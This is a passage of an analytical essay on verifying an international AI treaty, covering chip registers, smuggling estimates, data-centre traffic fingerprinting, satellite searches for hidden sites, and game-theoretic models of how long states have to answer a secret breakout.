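Strong verification in one area can't make up for weak verification in another. Even perfect monitoring of declared chips would be of little use if a tenth of a country's chips were at undeclared sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight treaty proposals and verification studies and finds that they focus more on monitoring known chips than on tracking new ones or finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as dangerous systems come to need less computation.

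### Counting the chips

A register of chips, their owners and their locations is the simplest part of verification. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate it as highly feasible and think it would take less than a year to set up. New chips are fairly easy to add because so few companies can make them. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Only three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the few factories and track them to registered sites.

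Chips already in use are harder to count, because nobody tracked them from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China without naming a company. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million, or 5 per cent of all frontier chips, unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. In a separate effort that covered only large sites, Epoch identified the facilities holding 15 per cent of the chips.

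Smuggling makes sales records less reliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China.

Physical inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors visit a declared site, check a random sample of chips against the register and install cameras to show that no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could start immediately if governments granted access. They also describe chips that prove their location by exchanging timed signals with servers around the world. A version secure enough for use between rival states is at least two years away, and replacing most of the old chips would then take more than a year. Adding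 a secure processor to existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

### What the missing 1.5 per cent would amount to

The scenario estimates that auditors could account for 98.5 per cent of chips, and in *Introducing Plan A* Alexander applies that estimate to China alone. Epoch's median estimate is that China had smuggled in 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of its total, which implies that it had roughly 2 million at the end of 2025. The 1.5 per cent that auditors could not account for would then be about 30,000 H100-equivalents.

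How much 30,000 hidden chips matter depends on the cap. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ FLOP, in the MIRI draft, to 10²⁷ FLOP. As before, the times below assume 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip at 40 per cent of full speed. They also assume that all the hidden chips can work together.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
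|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 23 hours | 96 days | 2.6 years |
| 300,000 | 2.3 hours | 10 days | 96 days |

The second row allows for the possibility that the 1.5 per cent refers to the world's chips instead of China's. In the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a commenter quotes the project's supplement, which estimates that a competent Chinese effort could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. If Epoch's 20.2 million chips are roughly comparable to H100s, 1.5 per cent of them is about 300,000, or 15 per cent of China's stock. The United States could then account for only 85 per cent of that stock.

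The number would also grow with the world's stock. The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project at the start of the deal, before allowing for detection. That would be no more than 1.4 per cent of the total only if the world had more than 100 million. The Plan A team says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains very uncertain.

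Outsiders can't currently confirm a figure as precise as 98.5 per cent from trade records. Across Epoch's range for smuggling, China's total could be anywhere from about 1.6 million to 2.9 million H100-equivalents, a gap more than 40 times the 30,000 chips in question. That gap reflects outsiders' uncertainty, and China might still declare every smuggled chip. But the United States would need inspections and good intelligence to check whether it had, and 98.5 per cent is better treated as a goal for them than as an established result.

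### Checking what the chips are used for

Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre's owner could account for how its chips were used and show that too little time is left over for a forbidden training run. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the owner can prove what the chips did for 90 per cent of that time, about 7 million chip-hours remain, which is a tenth of what the run needs, although ten such months would be enough. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a run takes about 700,000 chip-hours, so the owner would have to account for more than 99 per cent of each month's chip-hours.

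The accounts are useful only if the other side can check them without seeing everything the chips did. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to do this:

1. Monitoring devices on every data cable into and out of the site compute a fingerprint of the traffic. This is a short code that doesn't reveal the data but would change if anyone altered it.
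2. The other side receives the fingerprints, and the owner keeps the data.
3. Later, an auditor picks some fingerprints at random, and the owner must supply the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility checks that the data match the fingerprints and the declared work, for example by running the work again. It tells the auditor only the result.

Random checks can be effective even if they cover very little of the work. Suppose 1 per cent of a site's records are false and re-running a false record always exposes it. An auditor who checks 300 records at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one, whether the site has produced a hundred thousand records or ten million.

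A simpler method limits how much data a group of chips can exchange with the outside. Training across many groups requires them to exchange large amounts of data, while answering users' questions requires very little. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits distinguished training from answering questions. Monitors need to measure the traffic but not read it. As a result, they learn less about what the chips are doing.

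Estimates differ on how soon any of this could work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation immediately, but could after five years of serious effort. They think monitoring devices outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy, while new features inside the chips would take several years. Alexander estimates that Plan A's monitoring technology would take one to two years. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, though more intrusive inspection can often replace them.

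Judging by the engineering so far, "several months" looks optimistic for a whole country. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that covers a single rack of Nvidia chips, combining network monitors with re-running computations. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists as open questions whether the taps can handle the traffic inside a large data centre and whether manufacturers can produce enough of them in time.

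Estimates of cost are even less certain. Harack and colleagues say that the difficulty, cost and time of installing network monitors at scale are unknown. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft, Cankaya sets a target of keeping the cost of added equipment below 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1 per cent. At the MIRI draft's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a site with 100,000 of them holds around $3.1 billion in chips, so the added equipment should cost less than about $310 million, and ideally less than $31 million. Guards and inspectors would probably add to that.

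If monitoring can't give enough assurance, the parties can switch the chips off. Article VII of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires a shutdown whenever the treaty's technical agency judges its methods inadequate, and inspectors must then keep confirming that the hardware is idle. Koopmanschap and Barten regard shutdown as the reliable last resort for declared sites, because a facility's operator can cut the power to all its chips from one point. The owner would lose the use of very expensive machines, so a government has a good reason to pay for monitoring that works.

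### Searching for undeclared sites

None of these methods can find undeclared sites, a problem that Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave out of their proposal. Satellites are the main tool for finding such sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably show data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because that many chips need large and distinctive cooling equipment. In the study they rely on, a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, though four is a very small sample. Koopmanschap and Barten also note that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

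Electricity records have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that only 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world draw more than 10 megawatts, so investigators could examine each one. But a data centre drawing 100 kilowatts would be hard to pick out, because millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much electricity.

These figures apply to a site that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the 30,000 chips in the calculation above. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that searching for buildings might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but preferred to track the chips themselves. Smaller sites also matter more if developers can train one model across several locations, which Harack and colleagues assume will soon be practical. Whistleblowers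 could reveal a site of any size, but the parties to a treaty can't count on one coming forward.

### Which limits are easier to check?

| Limit | Main evidence | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Chip counts, accounts of chip time, samples of work | Inspections now; detailed checks on use within a few years | Better algorithms force the cap down, so smaller sites come to matter |
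| Ban on a kind of research | Interviews, whistleblowers, reviews of work at monitored sites | Interviews now; no dependable routine check | Ideas and small experiments leave few physical traces |
| Ceiling on measured capability | Tests of the model itself | Early versions soon | Tests can miss abilities |

A compute cap is the easiest of the three to verify, especially if it is high. Raising the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP means a secret project needs a hundred times as much chip time to break it. But a higher cap also permits more dangerous systems.

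Verifying a research ban depends mainly on monitoring people. Of the eight documents Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the two from MIRI propose tracking where AI researchers work. Interviews may uncover a programme with many staff, but they are unlikely to show that nobody has had a forbidden idea. Checks on declared data centres would help if the experiments need a lot of computation, so the ban is easier to enforce alongside a compute cap than alone.

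Under a capability ceiling, inspectors test what the parties care about. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties: the testers must know that they have the right model, the test must not expose either side's secrets, and it must actually measure the ability in question. Secure hardware could help with the first two, though existing chips may not withstand an attack by a major state. Better security would not solve the third, which is a scientific problem, because a poor result might mean either that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out.

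An escalator clause also fits a compute cap better than a research ban or a capability ceiling. A party can give notice that it will train with twice the permitted FLOP, and monitors can confirm that it went no further. It is hard to define a twofold departure from a research ban. For a capability ceiling, the parties would first have to agree on a scale that both trusted.

### What remains when a state stops cooperating

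Russia kept New START inspectors out simply by refusing to let visits resume. A party to an AI agreement could block most methods of checking how chips are used in the same way.

| Method | Whose cooperation it needs | What remains if the monitored state refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nobody's | Signs of construction and cooling at large sites |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Individuals, at most | Occasional evidence, possibly very detailed |
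| Chip production and sales records | Manufacturers and their governments | Counts of chips made elsewhere |
| Surveillance aircraft | The monitored state, for use of its airspace | Earlier pictures |
| Electricity records | Local power companies | Earlier records |
| Inspectors and cameras | The monitored state | Earlier counts |
| Network monitors and re-running | The monitored state and the host of the secure facility | Fingerprints already delivered |

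After a break, a government would still have a reasonable idea of how much large-scale capacity its rival was building, but would know much less about what the rival was doing with it. Harack and colleagues think that spying and cyber operations can produce important information but are unlikely to give reliable, continuous access to all the computation in a rival's data centres. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally. That would be worth doing even with an excellent treaty, since Washington could still use these methods if the treaty broke down.

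China would lose more information than the United States. The United States could still get production figures for chips made in Taiwan, but not for those made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. China would lose the figures for the much larger number of chips that TSMC makes for American companies. A treaty could reduce this imbalance by having chipmakers send their figures to both governments continuously, so that neither had to ask for them during a crisis.

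The lower the cap, the shorter the gap in verification the parties can tolerate. A declared site with 100,000 chips would need more than two weeks to complete a run that exceeds a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only seven hours if the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP. The strictest limits therefore depend most on uninterrupted access, which is the hardest thing to guarantee between hostile states.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's authors, describes the breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more neglected risk than a secret project. If so, negotiators should care at least as much about keeping monitors in place during a dispute as about finding the last few thousand chips.

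### Keeping the monitors running

Fingerprinting has an advantage in a dispute because recording can continue when auditing stops. If two governments fall out and stop sending work to the secure facility, auditors can check the months they missed once relations improve, provided the devices keep producing fingerprints and the owners keep their data. A late audit can't stop a violation in progress, but expecting one should deter some violations. The audit would also let a state that had complied throughout prove it.

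Cankaya points out in the working draft that shutting down the monitors would also alert the other side, because the fingerprints would stop arriving. Devices that report every hour would reveal the loss of access the same day, whereas an inspector who comes once a month may take weeks to learn of it. But the devices still need protection. Cankaya assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will have to watch the equipment for the foreseeable future, so fingerprints from a period when the guards were absent would be much less convincing.

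Verification equipment can also raise false alarms when nobody has cheated. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If it screened five million and made a mistake once in a million, it would raise five false alarms every day. In calm periods engineers would sort these out, but during a confrontation an alarm might look like proof of cheating. Cankaya therefore wants long testing to identify the usual faults, and agreed steps in which the owner discloses more and more until the parties can tell whether the alarm came from an error or deliberate cheating. The parties need to settle those steps in advance, because a government under suspicion will resist any new demand for access.

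A state that is about to leave the treaty has little reason to stay open during its notice period. The treaty could make monitoring a separate obligation that continues when a party suspends the cap, announces its withdrawal or uses an escalator clause. There is some precedent for this, since Iran kept admitting inspectors after it began to exceed its enrichment limits. A separate verification agreement with its own, longer notice period would also avoid the problem that arose with North Korea, where the right to inspect depended on NPT membership.

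A state that exceeds the cap for a limited purpose may well want monitoring to continue. If it has told the other parties that it will double the size of its largest training run in response to a non-party, monitoring is its best way to show that it has not gone further. A state that intends to race ahead lacks this motive and will probably remove the monitors whatever the treaty says. A separate obligation to allow monitoring would then help mainly by making the refusal an open breach.

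The rule that unverified chips must be switched off could also apply during disputes. Outsiders can tell whether a large data centre is shut down more easily than whether its use is permitted, since it gives off far less heat when shut down. But few governments would turn off valuable computers because inspectors from a hostile country had left. The rule seems more realistic for unused chips held in reserve than for chips that an economy or army depends on.

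### Limiting what inspectors learn

A government is more likely to keep monitors in place if they reveal little that an enemy could use. Coe and Vaynman describe this as a trade-off between transparency and security. Under Cankaya's design, confidential data never leave the monitored site, even in encrypted form, and the sensors that guard against leaks send out only an alarm. The state under inspection can require inspectors from different backgrounds who watch one another. Harack and colleagues would also let states delay checks on sensitive work, and advise governments to build AI facilities away from advanced military equipment so that inspectors visiting the facilities don't see the equipment.

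One proposal for work that both sides need to examine is a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, where neither can read the other's data. In a crisis, the host could close the centre if it stood in China or the United States. If it stood in a third country, both parties would depend on that country's government. Harack and colleagues note that where such hardware is placed affects how likely states think it is that a party will leave the agreement. Building a facility in each country could keep some auditing going if either closed, though each side would have to trust the guards at the facility in the other's country.

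The locations of data centres are the hardest information to protect. A register of every large data centre is also a list of targets, and a government that expects a war may regret having supplied it. Scher and Thiergart think that chips which report their own position might reveal only their general area. Harack and colleagues suggest research into containerised data centres that armed forces could move to undisclosed places while monitors stayed attached. Neither idea is ready to use. Satellites can already see very large sites, so disclosing locations would mostly expose smaller military facilities.

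## How much time does a party have to answer a breakout, and does that time shrink?

Monitoring protects a state only if it reveals a breakout while the state can still respond. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how much time the state has. In the model, a leading country and a follower stop making their AI systems more capable for 36 months but continue their safety research. During the pause, the follower may secretly start advancing again. The leader stays at its frozen level until monitoring exposes the breakout, and then restarts its programme.

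Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* is an illustrative working paper and not a forecast, so its mechanism deserves more attention than its dates. Gan chose the countries' payoffs without evidence and took several other numbers from judgments by the AI Futures Project. Anthropic's Claude worked on the algebra and wrote the code under Gan's direction, which is another reason for independent checks.

### How a six-month lead can last twelve months

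The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader already knows. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives an example of diffusion: a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Gan's calculation uses five symbols:

- *G* is the gap in capability between the two countries, and *G*₀ is the gap when the leader halts.
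- *a* is the progress the follower makes each month through its own research.
- *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month.
- *u* = *δG*₀/*a* is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader halts.

Once the leader has halted, the gap shrinks by *a* + *δG* a month. After *t* months it is (*G*₀ + *a*/*δ*)e^(−*δt*) − *a*/*δ*. Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

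*T*\* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*

People usually describe a lead as the time the follower would take to cover the gap at its current speed, which is *G*₀/(*a* + *δG*₀). The catch-up time is (1 + *u*)ln(1 + *u*)/*u* times this lead. That ratio is close to 1 if the follower relies on its own research, and it reaches 2 when *u* is about 3.9.

Suppose the follower is 100 points behind the leader and advancing by 16.7 points a month, which puts it six months behind. Diffusion supplies 13.3 of those monthly points, and the follower's own research supplies the other 3.4. If the leader halts, the gap falls to 59 points after three months, 31 after six, 12 after nine and zero after twelve. By month nine, diffusion adds fewer than two points a month because little remains to copy, so the follower has to close most of the remaining gap through its own research.

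But the twelve months are an assumption. Gan took both the six-month lead and the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, then calculated that diffusion would have to supply about 80 per cent of the follower's initial progress for the two to be consistent. The same catch-up time would require 94 per cent with a four-month lead and 58 per cent with an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured this share directly. If the real share is lower and the lead is still six months, the leader has less than a year.

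### The gap stays the same while the window shrinks

In Gan's full model, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling the compute used for research doubles research speed, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that breaks out in month 24 faces the same gap as one that breaks out on the first day, but has four times the research capacity.

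The catch-up time therefore falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two. It falls by about half instead of three quarters mainly because diffusion doesn't speed up as compute grows. Tests of the two countries' models would show no change during those two years, since both are complying. This is why Gan calls the visible gap a poor measure of the time to respond.

A fixed inspection standard can become inadequate for the same reason. Inspectors who reliably find a breakout within ten months would find it in time at the start of the pause. A year into the pause, they could find it more than a month after the follower had caught up. Gan suggests tightening the detection standard over time or setting an earlier end date for the pause.

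### How much monitoring the parties need, and how much they will pay for

Each country's payoff depends on who advances. Gan gives survival a value of 1 and control over the outcome a value of 4. The countries share control equally if both pause or both race.

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the other does not respond in time | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 |
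| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

The amounts subtracted at the end are 0.2 for pausing and 0.8 for developing AI. If monitoring exposes a breakout in time, the other country restarts development, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the other side catches it in time. If the chance of being caught in time is *q*, breaking out is worth an average of 3.2 − 2.2*q*. Compliance is worth 2.5, so *q* has to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent, for compliance to be worth at least as much as breaking out.

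If monitoring would expose a continuing breakout at a rate of *m* findings per month, the chance of a finding within a response window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). To reach 32 per cent, *m* must be at least *ξ*/*w*, where *ξ* measures how tempting a breakout is and equals ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383 here. With a window of 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.032, which corresponds to an average wait of at most 31 months before a finding.

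Each party must also prefer a monitored pause to a race. In Gan's example, a mutual pause raises each party's payoff by 1.5 compared with a race, and monitoring at a rate of *m* findings a month lowers it by 27*m*. Neither party will therefore accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. The rate needed to deter a breakout rises as the window shrinks, and it reaches this maximum when the window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. The catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9, and Gan describes cooperation as supportable until then.

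| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Least monitoring that deters | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

At month 24, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would lower both countries' payoffs so much that they would rather race and get 1.0. They might race even before then, because neither gains by pausing alone if each expects the other to advance.

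Deterrence in this sense offers little protection against a government that goes ahead anyway. At the 32 per cent threshold, a breakout would succeed 68 per cent of the time. If the parties spent their whole gain from cooperation on monitoring at the start of the pause, it would succeed 51 per cent of the time. Cutting the success rate to 10 per cent would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it. In this example, no agreement would be acceptable to a government that wants to be confident of stopping a breakout, and not just of making an attempt unattractive.

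### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
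| The two are equal in capability and compute, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The same, but a six-month lead is decisive | Never |

With monitoring at half the cost, the example stops applying at month 31.8, because the pause would end before the follower could catch up.

A compute cap needs to give parties a right to suspend the limit quickly on proof of a breach, whatever notice it requires for an ordinary withdrawal. If a country could lawfully answer a breakout only by withdrawing on Finke's four months' notice, the required catch-up time would rise to 10.89 months. By interpolation, cooperation would stop being supportable in about month four.

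Safety research, by contrast, leaves the follower's speed unchanged. In the baseline, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. Gan estimates that a commitment to match the leader's rate would cut the risk of catastrophe in a 36-month pause by 32 per cent. Applying that cut to the 10 per cent risk in the payoff table raises the value of a mutual pause from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes a breakout less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

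Near-equal rivals have the least time. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months even without diffusion, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the rivals are equally capable, a secret advance immediately puts the offender ahead. An agreement between them depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive, which neither side is likely to know.

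### How far behind is China?

Most measurements in months put Chinese models four to nine months behind American ones. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found that the gap averaged seven months from 2023 to December 2025 and ranged from four to 14. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the US government's testing centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

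Some reports in 2026 suggested that America's lead over China had almost gone. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which said the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. That figure measures the gap in scores rather than in time, and a small gap in scores can take months to close. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat a recent Anthropic flagship in one ranking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the American lead might have collapsed. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, reported the gap at that moment separately from the longer trend, because a trend line can hide a sudden jump.

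By late November opinion had moved back. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, and Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggests that the gap could widen to nine months because Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips and American companies made distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) harder.

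These figures mostly compare public releases, but internal models are the ones that matter in a breakout. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months. The article also cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. On past trends, that should give a lead of about 13 months, and distillation would explain how China has made up about half of it.

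Gan's follower does its own research at the pace that 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow. As a rough check, the compute estimate puts China at about 6 per cent of American compute. Under Gan's rule that quadrupling compute doubles research speed, China's own research would run at a quarter of the American pace, nearly twice as fast as the follower's. In the paper's closest case, the catch-up time is 9.1 months at the start, and cooperation is supportable only until month 8.0. So if the compute estimate is right and the paper's other assumptions hold, cooperation between the present rivals would probably stop being supportable before month 18.9.

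Washington could try to widen the lead before a pause. In Gan's simulations, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Anthropic argues that action on chip exports and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, though it competes with the Chinese companies and would benefit from both policies. A wider lead might also make the follower less willing to cooperate. If the leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race, and the follower would get only 45 per cent with or without the pause, the date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

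It is also unclear how large a lead would satisfy the United States. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. Qian thinks American fears rest partly on mistaken beliefs about China's advantages in fields such as electricity and data, so better measurements of the gap may not reassure anyone. Gan's critical window offers one way to define a sufficient lead, as one that leaves enough time to detect a breakout and respond, with burdens both sides will accept.

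### Where the model is weakest

The result depends heavily on how dangerous a race is. Gan tests this using the risks from the takeoff simulation, in which a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At first the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to restart is not credible. The threat becomes credible in month 6.1, after safety research has made a race less deadly, and cooperation can then be sustained only until month 10.4. Under a much lower estimate of 28 per cent, the countries gain less from pausing and will pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1.

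In these examples, governments can be too frightened to threaten a restart or not frightened enough to pay for inspections. The main example has a comfortable margin because its payoffs fall between these extremes. This seems a more serious weakness than any single uncertain number, since nobody knows what risks governments will perceive.

Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. A false alarm of the kind Cankaya expects could restart the race and destroy an agreement everyone was keeping. More monitoring would then carry that risk as well as cost money.

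The game has a single round of decisions, so a country that breaks out can't stop and the parties can't renegotiate afterwards. Repeated reviews could help, because each side would have future cooperation to lose, as in the yearly game in an earlier section. They would also give each side regular chances to reconsider. Gan leaves both effects out.

Catching up also does not necessarily win the race. In the simulation, if the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower passes the frozen level. But the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The breakout is decisive only if a temporary lead has some immediate use, such as a cyberattack. The danger in this example is much smaller for a government that cares only about who finishes first.

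The benefits of a long pause are uncertain too. Gan estimates that a 24-month mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's programme, but only from 99 to 79 per cent if both programmes run to completion.

Finally, Gan treats the growth of compute as given, but that growth is what makes the window shrink, and a treaty could restrict it. If neither side added chips, a secret programme that began in month 24 would be no faster than one that began on the first day. Growth may slow even without a treaty. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts this, partly because investors are unlikely to risk enormous sums at once when the returns are uncertain.

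### The overhang in Plan A

Plan A deliberately lets compute grow while it holds software back. Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, argues in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that this makes a breakdown much more dangerous. It calculates from the scenario's own figures that the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and the start of 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040.

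The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal failed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times as fast as in 2030, and if it failed in 2040, about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Gan's less extreme assumption about compute and research speed implies an explosion 10 times as fast in 2033 and 100 times as fast in 2040, which would shorten a year to about five weeks and then four days. Even four days is less than the week or so it would take to get from a suspicion to an inspection under the MIRI draft.

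Software adds to this overhang, because a country that broke the deal could immediately use every published method that regulators had banned as too dangerous. The number of countries and companies with enough chips to attempt a breakout would also grow during the 2030s. Forethought expects this to tempt a government to break out first, just because it fears another is about to.

How much danger the overhang adds depends on what would have happened without the deal. If an intelligence explosion was 99 per cent likely to cause human extinction anyway, making it faster adds little danger. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 per cent, the chips that the countries accumulated under Plan A could cause a disaster that would not otherwise have happened.

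Plan A relies on each side's ability to destroy the other's computing capacity after a breach. It also slows the growth of compute through what Rodriguez and Cox describe as a cap-and-trade scheme. In the scenario, compute grows about fivefold a year until 2033, close to Gan's rate, but only by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040, a period that includes the pause at the level of top human experts. In the middle of that range, compute doubles every 18 months instead of every six. On a rough scaling of Gan's example, cooperation could then be sustained for around four years instead of 19 months. That is still shorter than the planned five-year pause, which Plan A allows to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

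The same plan narrows the gap between the two rivals, which shortens the window again. Forethought puts the 2040 split of compute at 35 per cent for the United States, 20 per cent for China and 45 per cent for everyone else. With that split and a remaining US lead of six months, Gan's formula for a follower without diffusion gives China a catch-up time of 5.7 months at the start of a pause, already below the critical value of 6.89 months. Plan A also makes algorithms public, so even the six-month lead might not last.

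### Should a limit hold back hardware or software?

Forethought's alternative is to freeze the construction of data centres and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better software.

The main argument for Plan A's approach is that more compute probably offers a safer route to a given capability. Developers with plenty of chips can run very large models that reason in readable text, which people can check for signs of bad intentions. Developers with fewer chips would have more reason to use efficient methods such as "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers that people can't read. Forethought considers the safer route a major advantage of having more compute, although it thinks developers will eventually have to learn to make models that use neuralese safe.

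Software also leaks more easily than hardware. A secret project can use a stolen algorithm at once, but it would have to smuggle or make its own chips. If algorithms improve at the threefold yearly rate that MIRI's draft cites, the 30,000 hidden chips in the earlier verification example could do after three years what 810,000 could do at the start. Gan's problem would therefore persist in another form under a hardware freeze, because secret sites would become more capable as algorithms improved. As partial answers, Forethought suggests better security, a preference for algorithms that work only at very large scale, and software that runs badly on other people's chips.

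Freezing hardware would leave the parties with fewer chips to race with if the agreement failed, so they would have more time to react or negotiate. Letting software advance first would also be easier to reverse. If software progress turned out to be too dangerous, the parties could stop it and build more data centres instead, though that would take a while. If they let hardware grow first and found that they could not police it, they would have to demolish factories and data centres worth vast sums, which few governments would agree to do. Forethought therefore leans towards letting software advance first, though it isn't sure which approach is safer.

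Freezing hardware might also slow software progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, study the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In their model, spending on compute also drives the discovery of better algorithms, so this length grows in proportion to compute. A freeze would then restrain both hardware and algorithms, and new methods would add less to what hidden chips can do. But their model rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which is the danger that Plan A is meant to prevent, and they call their experimental evidence limited.

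Earlier agreements favour Forethought's caution. New START's limits expired on their final date, and the United States left the Iran deal in a day, so an AI agreement should not depend on lasting until the work is finished. Chips are also much easier to count than ideas. The best argument against freezing hardware is the loss of readable reasoning. How serious that loss is depends on whether such reasoning remains a reliable guide to what more capable systems are doing.

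A country could comply with a cap on the size of training runs for years while stockpiling chips, and the larger its stockpile, the less time other parties would have to respond to a breakout. An AI agreement would therefore also need to limit each party's total stock of chips, as the Washington Naval Treaty limited total tonnage.

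## Can leaving be made unprofitable in advance?

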